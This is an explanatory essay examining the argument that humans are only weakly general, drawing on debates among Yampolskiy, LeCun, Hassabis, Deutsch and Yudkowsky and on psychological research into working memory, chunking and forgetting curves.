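OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize agreed that Astra had passed the test and called it a step change, but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the test has a narrow scope and a fixed format. In its games, the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and each game has a definite goal and an end. Real situations are often messier. A new manager at a failing restaurant also has to discover the rules and choose what to aim for, but the staff may react differently to the same instruction on different days, and the manager gets no clear signal that the problem is solved.

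In April, ARC Prize had cited the gap between people and machines on these games as evidence that AGI did not yet exist, and by September the gap had closed. The refusal is consistent with that argument if passing ARC-AGI-3 is necessary for AGI but not sufficient, though it can look like a change of standard. The foundation's definition requires a machine to learn *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has shown human efficiency on one family of tasks, each of which takes a person a few minutes. The test does not cover skills that take months to learn, such as a language or a trade, and the notes a model keeps in the standard harness last only until the end of the game.

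## The argument that humans are only weakly general

Several AI researchers argue that people are not highly general. If they are right, a machine that met the ARC Prize Foundation's definition of AGI would not be highly general either. In their view, people seem general because they compare themselves with other animals and with one another, and because they rarely notice the problems they cannot solve.

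The published versions of the argument rely on different parts of it. In full, it has five premises and two conclusions:

1. A mind is general to the extent that it can solve, or learn to solve, many different useful problems within a given amount of time, memory and training.
2. People can hold only a few items in mind at once.
3. People remember inexactly and forget much of what they learn.
4. Much of a person's skill serves one domain and helps little in others.
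5. Many useful problems require more working memory, more exact recall or more widely applicable skill than people have.
6. People can therefore solve only a limited part of the useful problems that some possible mind could solve, which makes them weakly general.
7. A machine that only matches people is then weakly general too, so "human-level" does not mean "general".

Psychologists can test premises 2 to 4. Premise 5 is easy to overlook, but the argument fails without it, because a limit matters only if it hinders people. Forgetting phone numbers, for example, hardly matters to people who rarely need to know one. Most of the dispute is about premise 1, particularly which problems count and how much time and memory a person may use.

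### Tasks that no person could learn

Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI. A visitor asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that most people would fail too. The multiplication takes only school arithmetic, since 317 × 900 is 285,300, 317 × 13 is 4,121, and the two add up to 289,421. It is hard to do mentally because a person must remember the first product while working out the second.

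Some people can do much better than this. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, notes that people have memorised 100,000 digits of π with special techniques. He therefore tries to prove that humans are not general by looking for tasks that no person could learn. He calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, so one such task is enough. By 2020, narrow AI programs could estimate what people look like from their voices, recover passwords from the sound of typing, and predict from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes. Yampolskiy doubts that people without computers could learn to do any of these.

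He also quotes a thought experiment from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, where the connections are mostly local, so the brain combines signals from neighbouring points. Suppose someone cut a baby's optic nerve and inserted a device that shuffled the fibres into a fixed random order. The same information would reach the brain, but LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

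Some neural networks would not have this problem. If every input connects to every unit in a network's first layer, the network has no built-in assumption about which inputs are neighbours, so it learns equally well from shuffled and unshuffled images. But it usually needs far more examples to learn from ordinary images than a network with such an assumption built in. If LeCun is right about the baby, human vision is specialised, and that specialisation is part of why people learn to see so efficiently.

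A puzzle about routes shows a similar bias. In the travelling salesperson problem, the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Yampolskiy quotes Chollet's observation that people do much worse when asked for the longest route instead, worse even than a simple rule that always goes next to the farthest unvisited city. The map and distances are the same in both tasks, so people seem to rely on a feel for short routes that is little use for finding long ones.

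Yampolskiy also suggests that one could prove a task is beyond human learning by showing that it would take more than 120 years to learn, a generous human lifespan. That is about 3.8 billion seconds, so a person who studied one example per second without sleeping could not get through four billion examples. But this only rules out learning the task by studying every example, and a person might discover a rule that makes most of them unnecessary.

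The definition is the weakest part of Yampolskiy's proof. Every computable predictor fails on some sequence that another program gets right, so a future AGI would fall short of this definition just as people do. Yampolskiy argues that an AI could escape the No Free Lunch theorems by containing many algorithms and choosing among them, but a system that does this is itself an algorithm, so the theorems still apply. His examples show that people lack some abilities that machines can have, but not how large a share of useful abilities people lack.

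### Good at chess by human standards

LeCun has made the argument repeatedly. In a talk in Paris in February 2025, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized". In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, he said that evolution gave people the abilities that helped them survive, and that a $30 gadget could not beat people at chess if they had general intelligence.

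Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, argue that people in general are bad at chess, and that even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest player of all time, is good only by human standards. He is extraordinary compared with other people but not with the best programs, and writing a program that beats him is no longer especially difficult.

LeCun's explanation is that people lack the speed and memory to search through possible moves. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves. Looking four moves ahead, two for each side, means considering about 30 × 30 × 30 × 30, or 810,000, sequences. Even a grandmaster can examine only a tiny fraction of these and must rely on judgement to choose which.

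The chess example is good evidence about human proficiency, but less direct evidence about breadth. Carlsen can also do thousands of things that no chess program can. Breadth depends on how well someone must do a task for it to count, and most people can learn to play a sensible game of chess. Chess would be excluded for everyone only if the threshold were playing as well as the best machine, and that standard would exclude many other tasks too.

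People can easily write chess programs, which also complicates the example. Carlsen cannot beat the program, but far weaker players can build it. People are poor at winning chess games unaided, but they have solved the problem of finding some way to produce excellent moves.

Chess is an example of Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Walking and other tasks that people find easy have been harder for computers than chess, calculus and other tasks that people find hard. Moravec, whom Yampolskiy quotes, pictured human ability as a landscape with arithmetic and memorisation in the lowlands and movement and social interaction on the peaks, and computers as a rising flood that reached the lowlands first. The pattern suggests that how hard a task feels to people is a poor guide to how much computation it needs. This supports the claim that people are specialised, although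 a specialised mind can still do many different things.

### LeCun and Hassabis

The argument reached a wider public in December 2025, when LeCun called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis called brains "extremely general", and Elon Musk sided with him.

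Hassabis accepted that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. But he argued that a general system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models come close to this. On the chess example, he said that limited memory and time keep Carlsen from playing perfectly, but that it is amazing people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

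Part of this dispute is about the word "general". LeCun told Manyika that he had no doubt machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, but that he disagreed with the word. He thinks no system can ever be completely general. Hassabis does not think a finite system can be equally good at everything either. They still disagree about whether people count as general, which depends on whether the standard is what people could learn in principle or what they can do in practice.

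Chess and aeroplanes support Hassabis's view better than the theoretical claim about learning does, because they are cases where people have succeeded at problems very unlike the ones their ancestors faced. They are weaker evidence of how general an individual's intelligence is, because no single person invented modern science or could build a 747 alone.

### Unlimited paper and time

The theoretical claim relies on Turing-completeness, an idea from computer science. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. Some Turing machines can carry out any computation that any computer can, given the right instructions on the tape, and a system with this ability is called Turing-complete. A person can follow such rules by hand, so a person with unlimited paper and time could carry out any computation.

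*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on AI risk, uses this to argue that human limits are quantitative, not qualitative. When a system is too complex to hold in mind, people can write things down or group details into larger units, treating a series of chess moves as a strategy or a mass of traders as a market. The essay argues that if everything in the world can be described mathematically, people can in principle understand any of it.

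Grouping lets people with a small working memory reason about an economy without thinking of every shopper. It helps a lot when the details don't matter much to the result, but much less when they do, as in a long computer program where one wrong character can change what the program does.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that Turing-completeness under ideal conditions is beside the point. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing-complete, but say that even if they are, people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Suppose, for example, that a chess program examines a million positions per second. A person could find the same moves by carrying out the same steps on paper, but even at a very optimistic one minute per position, would need almost two years to do what the program does in one second.

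This is a good answer if generality depends on limited resources, as premise 1 assumes. Most differences that matter to someone with a problem to solve are only quantitative, like the difference between one second and two years.

Turing-completeness also fails to separate general minds from narrow ones. With unlimited storage, the general-purpose computers that ran Deep Blue could have carried out any computation, but nobody thinks this made Deep Blue a general intelligence. It had no way to work out what to compute when the problem was not chess.

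Hassabis's claim is about learning, which is more than following instructions. If a person's way of learning is itself computable, there is also a computable sequence that it fails to learn. The person could still produce that sequence by hand if given a program for it. Being able to run any program therefore does not imply being able to discover every program from data.

### Whether people can explain everything

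The physicist David Deutsch makes a related claim about understanding, that people can explain anything that can be explained. According to Physics Today's review, the theme of his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* is that reason, when it seeks explanations, is universal and has an unlimited ability to solve problems. Explanations in this sense are conjectures about how the world is, which people improve by criticising and testing them. Deutsch told the investor Naval Ravikant that the human way of creating knowledge is "the ultimate one", with none more powerful.

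Deutsch's claim is stronger than Turing-completeness because he means that people could come to understand why general relativity is true, as well as carry out its calculations. A six-year-old could probably learn to follow the rules of a simple Turing machine and, with enough paper, work through those calculations without understanding any of them.

The claim is hard to test, because people cannot list the explanations they are unable to think of. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming on the opposite possibility. Hamming noted that dogs can smell odours that people cannot, and saw no reason to be surprised if there were also "thoughts we cannot think". Neither position has much direct evidence, and Hamming's comparison makes unthinkable thoughts plausible without identifying one.

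Many people never understand relativity, even after someone explains it to them. A defender of Deutsch can say that they lacked time, interest or a good teacher. That may be right, but then the claim is about what people could eventually understand. A mind that can explain everything explicable in ten thousand years may still explain very little in a lifetime. So people could be weakly general in practice even if Deutsch is right about them in principle.

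### The comparison with chimpanzees

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, defends the idea of general intelligence without claiming that people can do everything. He points out that human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, but people can learn an enormous number of things that chimpanzees cannot. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

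People outdo chimpanzees at shipbuilding, medicine, algebra and law, though evolution did not prepare them for any of these separately. This would be a remarkable coincidence if human intelligence were just a collection of unrelated special skills. Yudkowsky infers that these activities share some underlying mental work that people do better than chimpanzees, but he doesn't claim to know exactly what it is.

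Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the same view in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the sea. People have travelled faster and deeper in machines they designed, although their ancestors needed to do neither. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people cannot learn to play chess as well as the best programs, at least within the time limits of a game. They think generality is a matter of degree, and that people have much more of it than Deep Blue.

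They advise judging generality by how much a mind can learn, and give the example of two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can reach places she has never visited and find a way around traffic. So some kinds of learning are much more reusable than others. Premise 4 amounts to the claim that much human skill is like Alice's. Yudkowsky's comparison suggests that people also learn enough in Beth's way to set them apart from other animals.

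Yudkowsky warns against concluding that general intelligence does not exist just because people cannot solve every problem. That would be like saying nobody is strong because nobody can lift a mountain. The warning applies to LeCun when he calls human generality an illusion, and to Goldfeder and colleagues when they say that human intelligence is not general "in any meaningful way". It doesn't apply to the claim that people are only weakly general, because that claim treats generality as a matter of degree.

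The comparison with chimpanzees shows that humans are much more general than the next most capable animals, but it doesn't show how close humans are to the most general mind possible. Some of the difference may also come from language and from knowledge built up over generations, and a person who grew up without either might be far less impressive. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no mature theory of generality and that they cannot say how to measure the range of challenges a mind can meet.

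### When every mind is narrow

Examples of human failure differ a great deal in what they show. The most useful way to sort them is by who or what could succeed:

| Who can solve it | Examples | Bearing on human generality |
|---|---|---|
| No feasible mind | Reversing a secure hash | None |
| Machines, but not unaided people | Predicting from a retina photograph whether someone smokes; matching the best chess programs | Direct evidence of a limit |
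| People, but only with tools | Multiplying ten-digit numbers; diving deeper than a whale | Depends on whether the tools count |

A hash function turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length. If the function is secure, there is no practical way to recover a random secret from its hash except by guessing. A secret of 256 random bits has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A machine that had made a billion billion guesses every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than one in 10⁴¹ of them. A program that already stored the secret could give the answer at once, but that is no reason to call all other minds narrow.

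Tools make it harder to judge what a person can do. Most people cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but they can with pencil and paper, using 100 single-digit multiplications and some addition. The paper only stores the intermediate results and the person does all the reasoning, so it is fair to credit the person with the multiplication. When a person copies moves chosen by a chess program, the credit belongs to the program or to the people who wrote it.

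Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argued in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014) that humans are "very far from being general intelligences" because they need problems in formats that suit human learning. He said they would be hopeless at predicting what a complicated, randomly chosen Turing machine does, and would probably score very low on the kind of scale that AIXI tops. One commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict random Turing machines. Armstrong answered that people still rank low on measures that do not refer to humans. He may be right, but his example does not show it, because every feasible mind would fail at that task.

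The same problem affects arguments from the number of possible functions. If the answer to a yes-or-no question depends on 100 yes-or-no facts, the facts can combine in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰, and a function gives an answer for each combination. Almost all such functions have no pattern, so storing one takes about 10³⁰ bits. If a brain could store, for illustration, 10¹⁵ bits, it could not store even one typical function, and neither could a machine with a million times as much memory.

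Goldfeder and colleagues are right that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions, but the same is true of every machine that anyone could build, including the adaptable AI they propose. By this measure, a person, a chimpanzee and a future superintelligence are all narrow, so the measure misses the differences between them that the word "general" is supposed to describe. LeCun accepts that every system is specialised, which is one of his reasons for abandoning the word. Another option is to keep the word but exclude functions that nobody needs from the measure.

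*The Relativity of AGI* makes a similar mistake when it says that humans do not satisfy "any formal notion of generality". It points out that people fail at large sums that are trivial for machines, and that they understand what speakers mean only because they have already learned the regularities of their surroundings. Failing at large sums is fair evidence of a limit. But every learner depends on regularities, so the point about language is not evidence against human generality in particular.

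### The version that survives

A defensible version of the argument compares people only with minds that someone could build, and only on useful problems. An unaided person can solve, or learn to solve, only some of the useful problems that at least one such mind could solve with a stated amount of time, memory and training, but far more of them than any other animal can. This is enough to show that "human-level" and "general" mean different things. It is also compatible with Hassabis's view that people are extremely general, if he meant relative to everything else known in nature at the time.

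It is uncertain how small a share of useful problems humans can solve, because nobody has a list of all such problems, and any list people draw up is likely to favour them. LeCun, quoted by Yampolskiy, says that people think they are general because they are general across the things they can apprehend, and they cannot imagine tasks outside their comprehension. For example, until programs found signs of smoking in retina photographs, few people would have listed this as a task they were failing at. There may be many more such tasks, but people cannot count them by introspection.

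The argument also assumes that a much more general mind is feasible. Armstrong questioned this with a toy model in which a mind has social, spatial and scientific intelligence, each scored from 0 to 100. The mind's power is the product of the three scores. In one example, minds with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) are equally hard to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised is the most powerful. Combining a social specialist and a spatial specialist in one brain might give only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205. If real minds were like this, people might be only weakly general and still be about as general as is useful.

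The numbers are invented, and in at least one real case the more general method did better. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a variant of the algorithm behind AlphaGo went on to break records in chess, outperforming methods built for chess alone, though it had to train separately for each game. Yampolskiy adds that an AI could in principle combine the skills of many separate programs, whereas people cannot copy skills from one brain to another. A single machine with an ordinary person's abilities, exact memory and the skills of a thousand specialists would solve many useful problems that no individual can. It would not need to be good at everything, and the No Free Lunch theorems do not rule it out.

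Such a machine would have less of an advantage over a group of people with computers. By combining specialists, written records and software, a hospital can already treat far more diseases than any one doctor. How much human limits matter therefore depends on how well people can work around them. Notes can make up for a small working memory only if the person can break the problem into pieces. People with narrow skills can make up for them by working together, but only if they understand enough of each other's work to combine it.

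## Working memory: how much a person can hold in mind

The argument that people are only weakly general relies partly on the claim that they can hold only a few items in mind at once. Psychologists have spent decades measuring this limit. Working memory is the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information during a task. Conway, Getz and colleagues, in *Working Memory and Fluid Intelligence*, give the example of mixing a Manhattan while a spouse talks about the day. The person has to remember the amounts of bourbon and vermouth while following the conversation. Someone who has made the drink many times needs working memory much less, because the recipe is in long-term memory.

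### Seven items or four

The best-known estimate of working memory's capacity, about seven items, comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956). According to *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2000), Miller meant the number partly as a rhetorical device. Miller was more interested in how people get around the limit by grouping items into larger units, called chunks.

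Cowan defines a chunk as a collection of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use. To most people, the letters "fbicbsibmirs" are twelve items. Someone who notices the abbreviations FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four chunks to remember, and can repeat all twelve letters. An estimate of capacity is therefore meaningful only if the researcher knows how people are grouping the material.

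Cowan looked for experiments in which people could not form new groups. In some, researchers show a large array of items too briefly for anyone to rehearse them. In others, participants repeat a single word while the list appears, which keeps them from rehearsing it. Under these conditions people retain three to five chunks, about four on average. They reach seven in ordinary tests because they have time to rehearse and group the items.

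Cowan lists seven rival views, including that memories fade with time however many there are, and that different kinds of material have separate limits. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, argues that the limit applies to the links between items. When people forgot a word from a list, they usually gave another word from the same list and very rarely one from outside it, so they seemed to remember the words but not their positions. Cowan (2022), in *Item-Position Binding Capacity Limits and Word Limits in Working Memory*, reanalysed the data and found a limit on the words too, in an experiment that reused the same words across trials. This dispute hardly affects the argument about generality, because solving a problem usually requires remembering both the parts and the links between them.

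### How many variables people can relate

Remembering four words is easier than seeing how four things affect one another. The psychologist Graeme Halford and three colleagues studied the harder task in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), using statistical interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose people rate fresh cakes above frozen ones by 2 points if the cakes are chocolate and by 5 points if they are carrot. This is a two-way interaction between freshness and flavour. If those gaps apply only to iced cakes, and the gap is 3 points for both flavours of plain cake, the interaction is three-way, and describing it correctly requires considering all three factors together.

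The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in reading this kind of data. They looked at bar charts of invented results on everyday topics and chose the wording that matched each chart. Every factor had two possible values, so a three-way interaction needed 8 bars, a four-way interaction 16 and a five-way interaction 32. To separate the effect of complexity from the effect of having more bars to read, Halford's team compared a three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems with the same total number of bars, and a four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems.

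Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones. They did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Halford's team concluded that four related variables are at the limit of what people can process. Announcing the results, the University of Queensland (2005) warned that a worker who faces too many variables may simplify the task and make the wrong decision, especially under time pressure.

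The study tested only thirty people on one type of problem, which is a narrow basis for a general limit. But the participants were experts at the task, so most people would probably do worse. The result also agrees with Cowan's estimate, which came from quite different kinds of experiment.

### A multiplication in the head

Mental arithmetic shows how quickly a task can use up this capacity. To multiply 346 by 278, a person can work out 346 × 200, 346 × 70 and 346 × 8, and keep a running total. Each row of the table shows the values the person must hold in mind at one moment, including those not needed until later. The last column counts their digits, leaving out final zeros, which are easy to remember.

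| Moment | Values to hold | Number of values | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing 346 × 200, by adding 68,000 and 1,200 | 346; 78; 68,000; 1,200 | 4 | 9 |
| Finishing 346 × 70, by adding 23,800 and 420 | 346; 8; 69,200; 23,800; 420 | 5 | 12 |
| Adding the first two products | 346; 8; 69,200; 24,220 | 4 | 11 |
| Finishing 346 × 8, by adding 2,720 and 48 | 93,420; 2,720; 48 | 3 | 9 |
| Adding the last product to the total | 93,420; 2,768 | 2 | 8 |

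The answer is 96,188. The hardest step is in the second row, where the person must add 23,800 and 420 while remembering the first product, 69,200, as well as 346 and the 8 not yet used. These five values exceed Cowan's average of four chunks, and most of them take up more than one chunk, since few people have any association with a number like 23,800. Even without trailing zeros, the values have twelve digits, well beyond the usual span of seven. A typical person will probably forget 69,200 and have to start again.

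A better method needs less memory. Since 278 is 280 − 2, a person multiplying 346 by 278 can calculate 346 × 280 = 96,880 and subtract 2 × 346 = 692. But the person has to notice the shortcut, and many pairs of numbers don't have one.

### The link between capacity and reasoning

A small working memory would matter little to the argument about generality if a larger one did not improve reasoning. Early evidence suggested that it did not. Conway and colleagues describe patients with brain damage who could repeat only two digits but functioned fairly normally on a wide range of complex tasks.

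Researchers responded by separating simple storage from storage during other mental work. In a reading span test, people read sentences aloud while remembering the last word of each. In a study that Conway and colleagues describe, scores on this test correlated at 0.59 with scores on a verbal college entrance exam, compared with 0.35 for remembering a plain list of words. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. The patients had lost much of their simple storage, which seems to matter less for reasoning than storage during other mental work.

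How strongly working memory capacity is related to reasoning is disputed. Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023), in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, report three results from meta-analyses, which combine many studies:

| Data | Correlation | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| 86 samples | 0.48 | 23% |
| 14 data sets, using factors estimated from several tests | 0.72 | 52% |
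| A reanalysis to correct problems in the first method | 0.85 | 72% |

The last column is the square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation between people on one measure that goes with variation on the other. Much of the gap between the estimates comes from measurement error. Luck, tiredness and the choice of questions affect scores on any single test, which makes the relationship look weaker than it is. If two abilities have a true correlation of 0.7 but each test has a reliability of 0.7, the expected correlation between the scores is 0.49. Combining several tests removes much of this error, so the higher estimates are probably closer to the truth. But they can also be too high, because some studies used arithmetic problems to measure both abilities, so being good at arithmetic raised people's scores on both.

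These correlations do not show that a larger working memory causes better reasoning. Neither do training studies, in which practice at memory tasks has failed to raise intelligence test scores. Hagemann and colleagues instead had sixty participants solve visual pattern puzzles while a second task occupied their working memory. Occupying the part of working memory that directs attention accounted for 15% of the variation in puzzle scores and, in a second study, 40% of the variation in scores on tests of working memory itself.

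Working memory therefore affects reasoning, at least in tests, but other things must too. Its contribution could be more than the 15%, because the second task left part of people's working memory free. These studies also compare people with fairly similar capacities. They suggest that someone who can hold five chunks will tend to reason better than someone who can hold three, but nobody knows how much holding fifty would help.

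### Larger chunks

Experts routinely appear to exceed the limit. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed three players, from novice to master, a chess position for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) summarises this line of research, in which masters can reproduce almost all of a position from a real game after a few seconds, while novices manage only three or four pieces. When the experimenters placed the pieces at random, players of every level did badly.

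Chase and Simon proposed that a master sees familiar groups of pieces where a novice sees single pieces. If so, a master's working memory holds no more chunks than anyone else's, but each chunk contains more pieces. The later paper *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* reports that strong players usually keep a small advantage even with random positions, and Sala and Gobet (2016) found something similar for experts in other fields. One possible reason is that a random position sometimes contains a familiar group by chance.

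The explanation is also incomplete, because masters sometimes recalled more groups than short-term memory should hold. Chase and Ericsson cite a later experiment in which tasks that normally disrupt short-term memory did not disrupt a master's recall of chess patterns. The master had apparently stored the patterns in long-term memory within seconds.

A student known as SF, who began with an average memory, acquired such a skill through practice. SF repeated back random digits read aloud at one per second. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reports that SF's span rose from 7 digits to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. According to *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980), SF explained at some length on the fourth day why no further improvement was possible. On the fifth day SF, a good long-distance runner, started turning the digits into running times,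 and the score jumped.

The digits 3492, for example, became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. SF treated numbers that could not be times as ages or dates, so 893 became 89.3, the age of a very old man. But Chase and Ericsson (1979) point out in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* that this method alone cannot explain a span of 79, since seven groups of four digits make only 28. SF also planned in advance how to divide each sequence into groups, and later into groups of groups, and could retrieve each running time from its place in that plan. Another student invented equally elaborate associations, based on dates and times of day, but had no such plan and did not get beyond about 18 digits.

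After SF had practiced with digits for three months, the researchers switched him to letters, and his span fell back to about six consonants. He almost never used more than four groups at any level of the plan. Chase and Ericsson concluded that his short-term memory capacity had stayed at three or four units, and that all the improvement came from long-term memory.

Chunking is therefore a good reply to the claim that people can't handle complex material, but a weaker one to the claim that they are only weakly general. It works where a person already has the right knowledge, which can take years to build. It helps least with unfamiliar problems, which test generality most clearly.

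Chunking also hides detail. *Planning Following Stroke* illustrates this with speed, which is distance divided by time. A driver who reads a speedometer needs to hold only one value, but that value alone doesn't show how the speed would change if the same journey took twice as long. To work that out, the driver has to unpack the chunk back into distance and time.

### Paper and software

Chollet extends the reply to tools. Machines will have faster processing, more working memory and perfect recall, but he calls these "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools" in a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. On this view, a person with a notebook and a computer already has most of what a larger working memory would provide.

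The multiplication supports Chollet. With a pencil, the person only has to handle a couple of digits and a carry at a time, because everything else is on the paper. Even the five-way interaction that Halford's participants could not handle becomes manageable. A person can write down the heights of the 32 bars, subtract them in pairs to get 16 differences, subtract those in pairs to get 8, and continue until one number is left. That takes 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers, and the result is zero if there is no five-way interaction. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* describes a similar effect in a reasoning test, which even people with low IQs could manage once they could deal with each rule separately.

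Towell, who writes about AI on a personal blog, thinks Chollet confuses storage with "simultaneous composition", Towell's term for relating many things to one another at once. Someone can write 500 variables in a notebook and look up any of them, but still has to think about them a few at a time, and so would miss a pattern that involves all 500 and does not show up in any group of seven. Towell's main example is protein folding. A protein's shape depends on how the units in its chain all affect one another, and scientists with supercomputers worked on predicting it for decades before DeepMind's program AlphaFold succeeded.

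Towell is right that notes don't enlarge working memory, but the conclusion about invisible patterns is too strong. A lamp could be controlled by eight switches and lit whenever an odd number of them are up. Knowing the positions of any seven switches doesn't help predict whether the lamp is lit, because the eighth can always reverse the result. But a person can predict it by checking the switches one at a time and remembering only whether the number up so far is odd or even. A pattern that spans many parts may therefore need very little memory if someone knows a step-by-step way to check it.

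Finding the pattern can be much harder than checking it. If five of the 500 variables interact and nobody knows which five, there are about 255 billion possible groups to check. A person with a notebook who checked one group a minute would need about 485,000 years, while a computer that checked a million a second would need about three days.

AlphaFold can therefore serve as an example for either side. People built it, so it is one of the external tools Chollet means. But Towell points out that nobody can follow the reasoning behind its predictions. A biologist who uses AlphaFold gets the shape of the protein without seeing how thousands of interactions produce it. Tools make up for most of the limit on what people can get done, but they help people understand a problem only when someone can divide it into pieces small enough to think about. Turing-completeness is also only limited reassurance,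 because a person can follow every step of a calculation without seeing how the steps fit together.

### Context windows

A language model's closest equivalent to working memory is its context window, the text it can draw on while it produces the next word. Several leading models accept about a million tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 750,000 English words. A person reading 250 words a minute would take 50 hours to read that much. The model can draw on any part of the text directly, and it adds its own intermediate results as it works, so the window also serves as a notepad. If the model multiplies 346 by 278 by writing out the steps, the result of 346 × 200, which is 69,200, is still available when it adds up the parts.

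The size of a model's context window is a poor guide to how well the model uses what is in it. GPT-5 got less than half the points for working memory in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework, which tests memory for sounds and images as well as text. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra did much better with the harness that preserved more of its history and reasoning, so performance depends on what is in the window as well as on its size.

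A million tokens is how much text a model can accept, while four chunks is how many separate units a person can keep in mind, so the two figures measure different things. Testers could make a closer comparison with Halford's method by increasing the number of interacting variables, while keeping the amount of text constant, until a model without tools or written steps drops to chance. If the model could write out its steps, the fair comparison would be with a person who had paper.

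### Whether a small store helps people think

Towell also argues that the limit is useful. Because people can consider only a few things at once, they have to simplify what they know into concepts and theories, which they can apply to new situations. Someone who could remember every detail of a thousand falling objects might never look for the law that describes them all. If this is right, human intelligence is general partly because working memory is small, and enlarging it could even do harm.

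People with less working memory tend to do worse on reasoning tests that require finding a rule, which is evidence against the plausible idea that a tighter limit produces better abstractions. That evidence covers only the narrow range of human capacities, though, and a memory a thousand times larger might remove the pressure to simplify. Astra is a possible counterexample, because it can hold far more than a person and still invented compact notations for the rules of unfamiliar games. The limits of its harness may have encouraged this. If so, the benefit came from pressure to write short notes, which designers can apply to a mind with a memory of any size.

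## Memory fidelity: how exactly people keep what they learn

A notebook extends working memory only while someone is using it. What people know without looking it up is in long-term memory, and memory fidelity is how accurately and for how long they keep information there. One premise of the argument that people are weakly general is that long-term memory is inexact and loses much of what goes in.

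Memory can fail in several ways. A doctor who read about a dangerous drug interaction ten years ago may never have stored it, may have stored it wrongly, or may have lost it since. The doctor may also still have it stored but be unable to recall it until a colleague mentions the drug. Experiments differ in whether they test storage, accuracy, retention or recall, which is why human memory looks very poor in some and enormous in others.

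### How fast people forget

In 1879 and 1880 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus spent seven months memorising rows of 13 nonsense syllables, with himself as the only subject. He had tried passages from Byron's *Don Juan*, but found their meanings too varied for careful measurement. After an interval he relearned the same rows and calculated his "savings", the share of the original learning time he no longer needed. A row that takes 100 seconds to learn and 60 seconds to relearn gives savings of 40%.

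Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment. Dros, then aged 22, spent about 70 hours learning and relearning lists of Dutch-sounding syllables. The table sets his savings beside those of Ebbinghaus and of Mack and Seitz, the two subjects of an earlier German replication:

| Interval | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
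| 20 minutes | 58% | 54% | 44% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 43% | 33% | 37% |
| 9 hours | 36% | 29% | 27% | 28% |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% | 27% | 32% |
| 2 days | 28% | 37% | 29% | 23% |
| 6 days | 25% | 31% | 21% | 17% |
| 31 days | 21% | 26% | 20% | 4% |

Ebbinghaus forgot more in the first hour than in the rest of the month. The four forgetting curves are very similar except at 31 days, where Dros did much worse. His curve measures savings in repetitions. Measured in relearning time, his savings after 31 days were 9%, which is still low. Murre and Dros suspect that this was partly due to the schedule, because he learned all the 31-day lists close together near the start.

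Savings measure the effort of relearning rather than what a person can recall. Murre and Dros imagine someone who learns any row in a single attempt and forgets it completely within ten minutes. They would show savings of 100% at every interval, because relearning would also take one attempt. Conversely, someone who can't recall a single syllable may still relearn the row faster than a new one, so some trace of it must have survived.

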